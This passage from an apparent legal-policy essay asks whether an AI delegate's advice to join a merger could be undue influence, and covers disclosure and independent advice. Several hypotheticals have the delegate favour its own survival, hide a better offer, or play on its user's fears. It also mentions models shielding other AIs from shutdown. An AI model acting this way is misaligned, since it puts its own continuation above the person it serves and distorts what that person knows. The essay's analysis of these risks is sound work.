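Between a ban and an ordinary inquiry, the law could allow conflicted mergers but ask for stronger evidence, such as the "clear and convincing" standard. That would stop more bad mergers and also more good ones. The calculation so far has assumed that the reviewer never blocks a good merger. Let f be the share of good mergers that the reviewer wrongly blocks, so that each proposal is worth

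(1 − q)(1 − f)G − q(1 − d)L − c

Suppose that under the ordinary standard the reviewer catches 70 per cent of bad mergers and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of good ones, and that under the higher standard those figures rise to 90 and 30 per cent. If a bad merger causes a loss of 100, the ordinary standard is worth 0.6 per proposal and the higher one 2.6. If the loss is only 20, the ordinary standard is worth 5.4 and the higher one 4.2. The two are equal when the loss is 50.

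A higher standard therefore makes sense for a merger that would hand over Ana's affairs permanently, and less sense for one that only lets the delegates buy electricity together. Requiring longer explanations would be of little use, because a maker with polished reasoning could provide them more easily than one with an honest but untidy record. The law should instead specify the evidence required, starting with tests of whether the delegate's advice changes when its own gain does.

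### Taking away the gain

The parties could also change the terms so that the delegate and its maker have little or nothing to gain, for example by dropping the extra computing power, preserving the delegate's memory whether or not Ana joined, and charging her the same fee either way. The delegate would have to know about and believe each change, or its incentives would stay the same.

Removing the delegate's gain from merging should reduce the share of bad proposals. In the illustration, unreviewed mergers are worthwhile if fewer than one in eleven would harm the principal. Suppose that terms without the gain cut the harmful share from 20 to 5 per cent. Unreviewed mergers would then be worth 4.5 per proposal instead of −12. A weak review that caught only half of the bad ones would raise that to 6, compared with 5 for an excellent review of mergers on the old terms. It is not known whether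 the real effect would be this large, because some mergers will be bad simply because a delegate misjudged them.

Some of the delegate's gain has to stay, because the joint agent needs more computing power than a single delegate to serve 1,001 people, and part of Ana's 8 per cent may depend on it. Langbein distinguishes conflicts that a trustee can avoid from those that come with the relationship, and accepts that discouraging the avoidable ones is often sound policy. Computing power for the joint agent's work would usually be unavoidable, but it would be easy to avoid a reserve that the old delegate could spend as it liked, or a bonus to the maker for each person who joined.

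To handle any remaining conflict, the parties could start with a trial. For three months, the delegates might bargain jointly over a few contracts while keeping their memories separate, and the maker would store the old version of each delegate. That would limit what Ana could lose. If a bad trial caused a loss of 20, a later inquiry caught 90 per cent of the bad proposals, and a court could undo only half of those, the inquiry would still be worth 4.8 per proposal. Langbein's rule would work well enough for the trial. The permanent merger would still need approval beforehand, and the reviewer would have three months of evidence about how the joint arrangement had treated Ana.

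## Undue influence when the delegate recommends the merger

Under most loyalty standards, a delegate that would gain from a merger may still go ahead with it if Ana gives her informed consent. But she would normally ask the delegate itself whether to consent. If the delegate abuses her trust to get that consent, she may be able to undo the merger for undue influence.

The leading English decision is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), about wives who had mortgaged their share of the family home to cover their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, explained that people try to influence one another every day and the law objects only to certain ways of doing it. Influence is undue if the consent it produced "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought a more precise test was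 impossible because relationships vary too much.

### Other grounds for undoing consent

| Ground | What Ana would have to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duress | An improper threat left her no reasonable choice | The maker threatens to stop paying her bills unless she joins |
| Misrepresentation | A false statement led her to agree | The delegate reports a gain of 8 per cent after calculating a loss |
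| Incapacity | She could not understand the merger | Ana has advanced dementia |
| Undue influence | Someone abused her trust or dependence to get her agreement | The delegate hides the better offer, knowing that she never checks |
| Breach of loyalty | Her fiduciary put another interest before hers | The delegate merges without asking her |

The American rules that Open Casebook reproduces treat threats of crime, and threats that breach the duty of good faith under an existing contract, as improper. RVCC's textbook chapter *Real Assent* calls undue influence a milder form of duress. That description fits a relative who nags someone into signing, but not an adviser whose client trusts him enough to sign without being pressured.

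New Law Journal describes a misrepresentation as a false statement by one party, or its agent, that induces another to make a contract. A delegate that told Ana nothing false but did not mention the group of 50 might not have made a misrepresentation, although courts sometimes treat a misleading half-truth as a false statement.

Incapacity concerns what a person can understand, but Lord Nicholls noted that someone can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under another person's influence. Breach of loyalty concerns the fiduciary's conduct, whether or not anyone consented. If Ana's delegate merged without asking her, it may have been disloyal, but it did not influence her.

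### How a claimant proves it in England

Some cases involve open pressure, such as threats or bullying, and the victim can prove what the other person did. Lawyers call this actual undue influence. In other cases, one person relies on another so much that she agrees to whatever he proposes, and there may be no act of pressure to prove.

In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had given almost all her property to the head of a religious sisterhood she had joined. Lord Justice Lindley reasoned in the Court of Appeal that if someone makes a small gift to a person she trusts, that trust alone does not prove undue influence. But if the gift is too large to be explained by friendship, charity or other ordinary motives, the recipient has to justify the gift.

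In Lord Nicholls's restatement of presumed undue influence, the claimant must prove that she trusted the other person with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The court may then infer that he abused her trust unless he produces evidence to the contrary, such as proof that she had independent advice.

In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), a father who was short of money persuaded his children to mortgage property they were due to receive under their parents' marriage settlement, as security for his debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure, but the children won because they were still under their father's control and knew little about business, and he did not come to court to explain himself.

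In certain relationships, the claimant does not have to prove that she trusted the other person. Courts conclusively presume that parents have influence over their children, trustees over beneficiaries, solicitors over clients and doctors over patients. They do not presume that anyone abused that influence, because, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, every Christmas present from a child to a parent would then be suspect.

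Lord Clyde, another of the judges, disliked the labels "actual" and "presumed". He reasoned that if the claimant wins, the undue influence was actual, however she proved it.

The claimant also does not have to show that the deal made her worse off. Ana could therefore challenge a merger that left her at 108 if she could prove that the delegate had abused her trust. In practice, people rarely sue over a good deal. A good deal is also less likely to call for an explanation, and the explanation has to be stronger as the deal gets worse.

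### The American versions

Section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts defines undue influence as "unfair persuasion". The victim must either be under the persuader's domination or be justified by their relationship in assuming that the persuader will not act against her welfare. The second condition fits Ana well, because she is entitled to assume this about a delegate whose whole purpose is to serve her.

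LexPlug's *Russo v. Miller* summarises a case in which a court adopted this definition. A woman with a history of psychiatric illness sold her land for far too little and without independent advice. The people who persuaded her were secretly acting for the buyers, and the court held that she could undo the sale.

Section 8.3 of the Restatement (Third) of Property covers wills and gifts. MacKenzie, Blum and Swanda write in *Influence* that the section's comments describe a doctrine that protects donors who are susceptible because of age, inexperience, dependence or weakness. ALI's *Idaho Supreme Court Adopts Property 3d Provision* (2024) reports that Idaho's highest court adopted one of these comments in *Gestner v. Divine* (2022). A presumption of undue influence arises if the alleged wrongdoer had a confidential relationship with the donor and the gift was made under suspicious circumstances.

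Section 8.3 would apply to a merger only by analogy, because Ana gets something in return and so the merger is not a gift. It would be suspicious if the delegate had drafted the consent form, or had asked her to sign it before she could show it to anyone.

A jury instruction from Illinois Courts sets a much stricter test for a fiduciary who wants to enforce a contract with the person he serves. He must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the contract was fair, that it did not result from undue influence and that the other person had independent advice. If a court applied this test to Ana's delegate, the merger could fail only because nobody else had advised her, even though she gained 8 per cent. Langbein's best-interest rule would not require independent advice.

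### Would the burden shift in Ana's case?

No English court has added AI delegates to the relationships that automatically involve influence, so Ana would have to prove that she relied on hers, which should be easy. Lindley described the typical case as one person having a duty to advise another or manage her property, and Ana's delegate does both. The maker's records might also show that she had accepted 196 of its last 200 recommendations within a minute. The test requires only trust, so she could meet it even if she accepted them because they were good advice and not because the delegate controlled her.

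The maker could cite Lord Nicholls's remark that a bank's relationship with a customer does not normally involve this kind of trust. But a customer usually knows the bank is selling her its own products, whereas Ana believes her delegate is on her side.

Whether the merger calls for an explanation depends on its terms. If 1,001 delegates merely bought electricity together, Ana's agreement would need no explanation. Her agreement is more surprising if she hands all her affairs to an agent that serves 1,000 other people, especially if she can never leave. The maker would say that an 8 per cent gain explains her agreement. Ana could reply that this gain does not explain why she passed up 12 per cent.

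She might find this harder to argue once mergers became common. The judges in *Etridge* decided that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily call for an explanation, because many wives have good reasons to give such a guarantee. If most people joined joint agents, courts might reason similarly about mergers. But if a few companies supplied everybody's delegates, people might all be joining because of the same biased advice.

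A benefit to the adviser is good evidence of abuse, though not strictly necessary. Lord Clyde's example of abuse was a relationship that leaves one person worse off and gives the other a benefit beyond what anyone would expect from it. A tenfold increase in the delegate's computing budget would fit that description, and the maker's $2 a month might too. Page, in *By Whom Undue Influence May Be Exerted*, part of an older American treatise, states that the person exerting the influence does not have to gain personally. This helps Ana, because she could succeed without settling whether software can have a stake in anything.

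Ana would also have better evidence than the wives in *Etridge*. Lord Nicholls observed that nobody can investigate what a husband and wife say to each other at home. Her conversations with her delegate probably exist as text, though the maker may hold the only complete copy.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

The doctrine developed among people, whose powers of persuasion are limited. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether AI systems are now more persuasive than the best human persuaders. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people to persuade and almost 19,000 conversations.

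In the first three experiments, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. Participants weren't told whether they were chatting with an AI or a human, and a typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

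| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the human persuaders did reliably better than the AI average.

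The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its average message had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

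Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt the persuader had made things up.

In the fourth experiment, which used real money, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

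When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the political chats, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also couldn't detect the AI's effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading does little to protect Ana, because she only has to agree to the merger once. By the time the argument stopped convincing her, 1,000 other people might be relying on her consent.

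In these experiments, the AI knew almost nothing about the people it was talking to and had never done anything for them, whereas a delegate may have given its principal years of successful advice and have a detailed record of what persuades them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. They add that AI's persuasive advantage over human strangers may not extend to people the listener already trusts. If it doesn't, Ana would benefit from asking her sister for a second opinion.

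*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) shares the concern about long-term relationships. It suggests that systems which adapt to a user's personality may gain more influence over the user's behaviour, but notes that there is little systematic research on the possible harms. Familiarity could also reduce a delegate's influence, since a person who had used it for years might learn when to distrust it.

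The participants in these experiments were also deciding about public policy or a £1 bonus, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them. A person might be much more careful with her own savings, and a delegate that hasn't been told to persuade might present both sides. So the experiments show what an AI system can do in a short conversation when instructed to persuade, which is relevant if a maker wants its customers to merge. They don't show how often a delegate would push Ana towards a merger without being told to.

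### Can a truthful argument be undue?

Under the Illinois jury instruction, undue influence requires "more than just advice or persuasion" and more than an appeal to someone's own reasoning. By this standard, a strong argument is not undue influence merely because it succeeds. Otherwise, lawyers could not safely give clients persuasive advice.

The result about the number of claims complicates this. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations and cannot tell which is right. Each claim may add a little support, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. In both cases the listener is responding to reasons, but people may instead treat a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. If Ana did this, the delegate got her agreement largely by writing more than she could check.

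Suppose first that Ana's delegate gives her an accurate and complete account. It tells her what she would gain, that the group of 50 has offered her more, how much the merger would improve the delegate's own chance of survival, and that she may be unable to leave. If she still chooses the larger merger, perhaps because she thinks a bigger group will bargain better, the delegate's influence is hard to call undue. The maker's case would be even stronger if the account were short.

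Suppose the delegate mentions only the 108. Everything it tells Ana is true, and it answers every question she asks, but she doesn't know enough to ask about the group of 50. Lord Nicholls wrote that a husband who manages the family's money owes his wife "candour and fairness", and abuses his influence if he puts his own interests first and chooses for them both on that basis. The delegate has done much the same by deciding which facts Ana will choose from. This is probably her strongest case of undue influence, but she could easily miss it, since people who fail to notice false claims are even less likely to notice an omission.

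A delegate that uses Ana's fears is harder to judge. Suppose it has learned from years of messages that she is terrified of losing her home, as her parents lost theirs. Late one evening, after she gets an unexpected bill, it writes that its replacement may not know her contracts and could miss a mortgage payment. The risk is real, and a good adviser would mention it. But the delegate doesn't mention that the maker could remove most of the risk by transferring her records to the new system. It also raises the subject when she is least able to think calmly.

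Lord Nicholls included the exploitation of vulnerable people in undue influence, so a court could look at the timing and at whether the delegate had exaggerated the danger. If the delegate had raised the same risk on an ordinary morning, and had told Ana how likely it was and what the cheaper solution was, her fear would have been a reason for her to weigh. The case would be closer to duress if the maker threatened to let the payment fail.

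Lord Nicholls allowed a husband some natural exaggeration about the future of his business. There is less reason to allow a delegate the same. A wife can usually recognise her husband's optimism and often shares in the success of the business, whereas Ana uses her delegate partly because she expects its estimates to be reliable.

### Who influenced Ana?

An AI system isn't a legal person. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) observe that courts have generally applied the doctrine of undue influence to influence between humans, while AI systems are not sentient and pursue purposes that humans define.

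If the maker trained or instructed the delegate to promote mergers, this is not a serious obstacle, because the maker influenced Ana through software, much as a company might use a sales script.

Unintended bias is a harder case. The maker could argue that it never tried to influence Ana and that, as Lord Nicholls put it, undue influence means that someone has misused their influence. Ana could answer that courts ask how her intention came about, and that Lord Nicholls also recognised that a husband may mislead his wife "wittingly or unwittingly". A court might find the misuse in the maker's decision to let the delegate advise on a merger from which the delegate would gain, without testing whether the prospect of gain would distort its advice.

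*The Phantom Agent* argues more generally that legal intent has never simply described someone's mental state, because courts have always inferred it or attributed it to others for practical reasons. Courts can therefore attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people through doctrines such as agency. For a delegate, the question is which people. Ana is its principal, so if the law attributed its conduct to her, she would have unduly influenced herself.

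Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, avoids that result by placing fiduciary duties on the company that deploys the system, limited to what the system has undertaken to do. Marks would not let the company disclaim these duties in standard terms of service. He also thinks courts can impose them now, while Genasci Smith and colleagues expect legislation to be necessary. Under Marks's approach, the maker of Ana's delegate would have to answer for its advice even if nobody at the company had heard of the merger.

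No court seems to have decided whether an AI adviser can exert undue influence. *When AI causes harm* (Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum, 2026) describes negligence and product liability lawsuits about chatbots and mental health crises. *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (New Law Journal, 2026) discusses misrepresentation and concludes that claimants must seek a remedy from the system's developers, operators or deployers.

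Barnes & Thornburg's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) describes the opposite situation, in which someone who had settled a lawsuit asked ChatGPT how to get out of the settlement. The other side then sued OpenAI for interfering with the agreement, among other things. If the interference claim succeeded, the operator of a joint agent might try a similar one against the maker of any AI system that advised Ana to leave.

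A law against manipulative AI would not necessarily decide whether Ana's agreement is valid. *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* notes that the EU's AI Act prohibits some forms of manipulation, but the Act does not apply in the UK, and people will sign contracts regardless of what it prohibits.

### Whether the other parties are bound

If the company that made Ana's delegate also runs the joint agent, that company is both the source of the influence and the other party to the deal. If a different company runs the joint agent, it may not have known about the advice she received, and the other 1,000 principals almost certainly didn't.

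*Barclays Bank v O'Brien*, which the House of Lords decided in 1993, was a similar three-sided case. A husband told his wife that a mortgage on their home would secure only £60,000 and last three weeks. She signed without reading it, but it covered his company's whole overdraft, which grew to more than £154,000. The bank had not lied to her, but the court let it enforce the mortgage only up to £60,000.

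Lord Browne-Wilkinson explained that the wife's right to undo the deal binds the bank if the husband was acting as the bank's agent or if the bank had notice of the facts. Notice can be constructive, meaning the law treats the bank as knowing something it did not actually know.

The agency route would help Ana if the organisers had promised her delegate more computing power for bringing her in. The delegate would then have been secretly working for the other side, like the persuader in *Russo*. Without such an arrangement, the delegate's knowledge of its own bias probably would not count as the organisers' knowledge. *Etridge* similarly held that a bank is not automatically treated as knowing what a solicitor learned while advising the wife, because he was acting for her alone.

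Notice would be the more common route. Before *O'Brien*, the other party generally had to know about the misconduct. Since then, a bank must take precautions whenever someone guarantees another person's debts and their relationship is not commercial, chiefly by making sure that a solicitor has advised the guarantor. The bank does not have to find out whether there was undue influence, but if it skips the precautions, the law treats it as having notice of any that occurred.

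Ana's merger looks better for her than a guarantee, since she expects to gain. It is closer to a couple's joint loan, for which English law requires special precautions only if the lender knows that the money is really for one of them. In *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt*, a husband pressed his wife into a joint loan that the lender believed was for a second home. He spent the money on shares and lost it, but the lender could still enforce the mortgage.

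A more recent UK Supreme Court case, *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025), gives Ana a better argument. A woman had £150,000 in savings and a mortgage-free home worth about £600,000. Under her partner's undue influence, she exchanged both for a house he was building, and the couple then mortgaged that house. The bank knew that £39,500 of the loan, just over 10 per cent, would pay off his car loan and credit card.

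The lower courts thought this was too small a part of the loan to matter. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a lender must take the usual precautions if more than a trivial part of a loan pays one partner's debts at the other's risk. It preferred a clear rule to an assessment of each loan as a whole.

Ana's merger is also mixed, because it offers her 8 per cent and her delegate ten times the computing power. The company that runs the joint agent would know this because it set the terms. A court that followed *Waller-Edwards* could require that company to take precautions even though most of the benefit went to the principals. But the rule is about people who take on someone else's debts, and judges may not want to extend it to Ana, who takes on none. They might also class her relationship with the delegate's maker as commercial because she pays for the service.

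Even where the automatic precautions do not apply, a lender cannot ignore signs that something is wrong. The operator deals with all 1,001 people at once, so it would be well placed to notice if every principal with a certain maker's delegate had agreed within an hour, or if none of them had asked a question. Either could justify closer inquiry.

The joint agent did not exist when Ana agreed to the merger, but it may later absorb her delegate's memory, including a full record of how the delegate persuaded her. English courts look at how the transaction appeared to the other party, so knowledge gained after the merger probably would not make it voidable against the other principals. The record would still be valuable evidence against the maker.

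American law also protects innocent parties. In a 1973 Pennsylvania decision reproduced by Leagle, a woman could not use a third person's undue influence as a ground for undoing a transaction, because the other party had promised something of value in good faith. According to Page, the protection does not cover someone who gave nothing of value or knew of the influence. The other 1,000 principals have each given up some control of their own affairs in exchange for Ana's participation, and a court would probably count that as value. She might then have a good claim against the maker but still be unable to leave the merger.

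## Disclosure and independent advice before the principal consents

If the other 1,000 principals joined in good faith, Ana may be unable to leave the merger even after proving that her delegate misled her. She would be much better off making a sound decision before she agrees. Her consent also matters to the delegate and its maker, because valid consent usually excuses a conflict of interest. Langbein lists the beneficiary's consent among the exceptions that have made the sole-interest rule less harsh in practice than it sounds.

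### What makes consent valid

Section 216 of the Restatement (Second) of Trusts generally stops a beneficiary from suing the trustee over something she agreed to. Her consent does not count if she lacked legal capacity or if the trustee got it by improper conduct. It also does not count if she did not know her rights and the facts that could affect her decision, unless the trustee reasonably believed she knew them. If the trustee had an adverse interest, her consent counts only if the bargain was also fair and reasonable.

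Section 8.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency requires the agent to act in good faith, disclose the material facts and otherwise deal fairly with the principal. Her consent must concern either a specific transaction or a type that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the agent's work. A sign-up term that allowed "any merger" would probably fail this test today but might pass if mergers became routine.

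Under the agency rule, an agent need not disclose facts that the principal has said she does not want to know. This is risky for Ana, who may once have told her delegate to spare her the details. She probably meant details like electricity tariffs, and a delegate acting in good faith would not take the remark as permission to hide its own gain.

Suppose Ana knows about the group of 50 and still chooses the larger merger. The merger would probably bind her under either rule, because a bargain that takes her from 100 to 108 can be fair without being the best available. But if the terms gave her half the weight of every other principal for no good reason, the trust rule would let her challenge the merger even though she had read the terms.

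Ana would also need to know that she has the right to refuse, and that without her consent the delegate's gain might let her undo the merger. Lazard's investors voted without anyone having explained their rights to them.

### What the delegate would have to disclose

| Subject | What Ana should hear |
|---|---|
| The delegate's gain | Its chance of survival would rise from 40 to 95 per cent, and its computing budget would grow tenfold |
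| The maker's gain | It would earn $2 a month from her and $2,002 a month from the whole merger |
| Other payments | Any bonus or commission from the organisers |
| Alternatives | She could stay out, at 100, or join the group of 50, at 112 |
| Uncertainty | The figure of 108 is an estimate, and she could end up below 100 |
| Control | She may lose the power to dismiss whoever runs her affairs, and her weight may shrink |
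| What nobody can undo | The joint agent may train on her records, pass on her information and sign contracts that others rely on |

Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to disclose business relationships that could influence an agent's decisions, such as referral fees and revenue sharing. That covers the maker's business interests but not the delegate's own bias towards survival, which the delegate may not know it has. The disclosure rule in agency law extends to facts that an agent should know, so by analogy the maker would have to test for the bias and report the result.

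The report would be more useful to Ana if it included test results, for example that the delegate chose the merger that preserved its memory in 150 of 200 tests where two mergers were equally good for the user. She would learn very little from "This system may have an interest in merging."

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if the consumer has the time, attention and skill to assess it, and an alternative if she dislikes the terms. Ana, who accepts most recommendations within a minute, would often not meet those conditions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would therefore also require a user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, but not before every action, since that would defeat the purpose of having an agent. A merger seems an obvious candidate for this requirement, but express consent would add little if Ana gave it as quickly as she accepts other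 recommendations.

### Experiments on disclosed conflicts

Disclosure can also change the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jars closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate. Others earned more if it was high, and the experimenters disclosed this to only some of the estimators.

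Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $20 when it was hidden and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict allowed for it, but not by enough. Their estimates were a little over $1 higher than those of estimators who didn't know, and they earned less.

The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or because they feel that a listener who has been warned is responsible for herself.

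In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict trusted the adviser less but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure fell when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, when people decided in private, and when they could change their minds later.

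Other results are neutral or more favourable to disclosure. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported the finding in the title. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who had to disclose any conflict were more likely to avoid one. Sah later found that disclosure could make advice less biased when it reminded advisers of a professional norm of putting clients first. Whether disclosure backfires therefore seems to depend on the setting.

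These advisers were human, and we don't yet know how an AI delegate with a stake in its own survival would respond. It may have no conscience to relieve. But training could produce the same exaggeration if the maker rewarded the delegate whenever users accepted its recommendations. Users who had read a warning would discount mild recommendations, so the training would favour stronger ones. The maker could check for this by comparing the delegate's advice on identical offers with and without the warning.

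The social pressure may be weaker with software, since few people worry about offending a program. Ana might still hesitate to overrule a delegate she will depend on tomorrow. The recent experiments on AI persuasion do not show whether the pressure is weaker, because the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to an AI.

The findings on pressure suggest some easy precautions. Someone other than the delegate could send Ana the disclosure, and she could reply where the delegate cannot see her answer. The result about avoiding conflicts may be even more useful, because a maker that has to publish the bonus it receives for each person who joins may prefer not to take one.

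### What an independent adviser must know

In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar*, an elderly woman gave her nephew almost all her property. The opening of the judgment, in SupremeToday's *Inche Noriah binte Mohamed Tahir Versus Shaik Allie bin Omar* (1928), describes her as "wholly illiterate and of great age". The trial judge in the Straits Settlements, a British colony that included Singapore, set the gift aside. An appeal court reversed his decision, and she appealed to the Privy Council in London.

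A solicitor had made sure that the aunt understood the deed and was signing it freely. But he had not asked enough questions to discover how little she would have left, or told her that she could instead leave the property to her nephew in a will, which she could change later. The Privy Council held that the nephew had not rebutted the presumption of undue influence.

Lord Hailsham explained that independent legal advice is not the only way to rebut the presumption of undue influence. The person who benefits has to prove that the gift came from the "free exercise of independent will", and the most obvious proof is that the giver received full advice from an independent and qualified person. In *Reconsidering Independent Advice*, Maher and Puttick (2020) summarise the decision as requiring the advice that a competent and honest adviser would give if acting solely in the giver's interests.

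Ana's adviser could easily repeat the solicitor's mistake. An adviser who sees only the merger contract may think it a reasonable way to gain 8 per cent. The adviser would also have to know what else Ana owns, how much of her life the delegate runs, and that the group of 50 has made an offer. A trial merger is the equivalent of the will, because it would give her much of the benefit and let her change her mind.

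An adviser depends on whoever supplies the facts. The Law Society of Ireland's *The presumption of undue influence* recommends sending the adviser a letter that gives the property's professional valuation, the giver's other assets and the family's circumstances. If Ana's delegate wrote the letter, it could leave out the group of 50 again, so the adviser should be able to search Ana's records and incoming offers directly.

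### The steps in *Etridge*

The House of Lords set out in *Etridge* the steps a bank should take when a wife guarantees her husband's debts. The table adapts those steps to a merger in which a separate company runs the joint agent.

| Step for the bank or solicitor | Equivalent for Ana |
|---|---|
| The bank contacts the wife directly, asks her to choose a solicitor and explains that his advice will make it hard for her to dispute the guarantee later | The operator contacts Ana without going through her delegate |
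| The bank sends the solicitor the financial facts | The operator sends the terms and everything it has promised the delegate or its maker |
| The solicitor meets her in person, without her husband | The delegate cannot join, read or summarise the conversation |
| He explains the documents and the worst that could happen, including losing her home | The adviser explains that she might lose control of her affairs for good |
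| He tells her that the choice is hers and asks whether she would rather negotiate | She could ask for a right to leave within a year |
| With her permission, he confirms to the bank in writing that he has advised her | The operator waits for this before admitting her |

If the bank withholds information that the solicitor asks for, the solicitor should refuse to give the confirmation. If the bank suspects that the husband has misled his wife, it must tell the solicitor why.

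Keeping the delegate out of Ana's meeting with the adviser may be harder than asking a husband to wait outside, because the delegate probably runs her calendar and reads her messages. It might learn about the meeting and could answer the adviser's points when talking to her that evening. She might have to use a different device and pause the delegate's access until she has decided.

The steps concentrate on the risks of the guarantee, and the solicitor discusses alternatives mainly as changes to its terms. An adviser could follow every step without learning about the group of 50, so Ana also needs the wider inquiry that the solicitor in *Inche Noriah* failed to make.

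The Court of Appeal had wanted solicitors to go further and satisfy themselves that the wife was free from improper influence, refusing to act if she was not. Lord Nicholls thought this would be intrusive and expensive, and that solicitors usually lacked the evidence to do it well. He quoted an earlier judge who did not think that independent advice "means independent and competent approval". A solicitor who thinks the deal is bad should say so and explain why, but the wife may still go ahead. The solicitor should withdraw only if it is "glaringly obvious" that someone is seriously wronging her.

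The wives' lawyers had told the court that the system was a charade and that everybody knew the perfunctory advice was useless. Lord Nicholls called the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the cases, but he still let banks assume that a solicitor had advised properly unless they knew, or should have realised, otherwise. If Ana's adviser skimmed the contract and approved it, she might remain in the merger with a claim for damages against the adviser.

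### If Ana would obey anyway

An Australian case shows that good advice can achieve little. Ms Thorne met Mr Kennedy, a wealthy property developer, on a website and moved to Australia to marry him. Eleven days before the wedding, he gave her an agreement about money and told her there would be no wedding unless she signed. Under the agreement, she would get nothing if they separated within three years. An independent solicitor advised her and called it the worst such agreement she had seen. Ms Thorne understood the advice but signed, and did the same with a similar agreement soon after the wedding.

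In Thorne v Kennedy (2017), the High Court of Australia held that a woman could escape the prenuptial and postnuptial agreements she had signed. The trial judge had found that she believed she had no choice, and that she would have had no job, visa or home if the relationship had ended. The majority thought that signing the agreements despite understanding how bad they were for her could itself be evidence of undue influence. They also considered whether she had time to reflect on the advice she received.

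Maher and Puttick use the case to distinguish advice that informs a person from advice that frees her from another's influence. If the person who exerted that influence is also the other party to the deal, they think the advice must actually free her and the court should judge this from her point of view. If the other party is a third person, such as a bank, they would still require advice capable of freeing her, but would let the bank rely on a reasonable belief that the advice had freed her.

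If the maker of Ana's delegate also runs the joint agent, it could not defend the merger with a signed certificate of advice alone. A separate operator would have an easier defence.

The operator would also know more than a bank usually does. If advisers recommend against the merger to 100 principals and 95 join anyway, some of the 95 may have good reasons, such as friends in the group. But if almost nobody follows an adviser who disagrees with the delegate, the operator can hardly believe that the advice is freeing people from the delegate's influence.

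Evidence about wives who guaranteed debts suggests that such a pattern is possible. Maher and Puttick report a 2004 Australian study by Jenni Millbank and Jenny Lovric, which found that most of the wives got no independent advice. The advice others got was often rushed and limited to explaining the documents, and even wives whom solicitors strongly advised not to sign tended to sign anyway.

A serious objection to undoing consent given against advice is that adults are entitled to make bad bargains, and a court that lets them escape may be treating them as incapable. Maher and Puttick also note a perverse incentive, since a person who is strongly warned could take the deal's benefits, knowing that the warning improves her chances of getting out later. So it should not be enough that Ana ignored her adviser. A court should look at why she did, and whether she had a realistic alternative.

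Independent advice often cannot give the principal an acceptable alternative to consenting. Ms Thorne's solicitor could not give her a visa or a home. If Ana's maker plans to stop supporting delegates that stay out, her adviser can only help her understand a bad choice. The maker could do more to make her choice free by promising to run an unmerged delegate for another year, on the same terms, whatever she decides.

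### Who counts as independent

The husband's solicitor can sometimes advise the wife too. Lord Nicholls recognised that such a solicitor might rank her interests lower, "perhaps unconsciously", and that she might speak less freely to him. He still allowed the arrangement because a separate solicitor costs more and a family solicitor may know her better. The solicitor must act for her alone when advising her, and must stop if another interest might affect the advice.

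This compromise relies on a professional who can recognise a conflict and be punished for ignoring it, so it works poorly with AI advisers. Ana's cheapest second opinion would come from another AI system, possibly the same model under a different name.

Suppose Ana's delegate recommends a harmful merger in 20 of every 100 cases. An adviser whose errors are independent of the delegate's, and who misses a quarter of the harmful mergers, would let 5 through. A copy that shares all the delegate's errors would let all 20 through, and Ana would feel safer because two advisers had agreed.

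Models from different companies may still share training data and habits. Some models have protected other AI systems from shutdown without being told to. An adviser that expects to be invited to merge may also have a stake in merging becoming normal.

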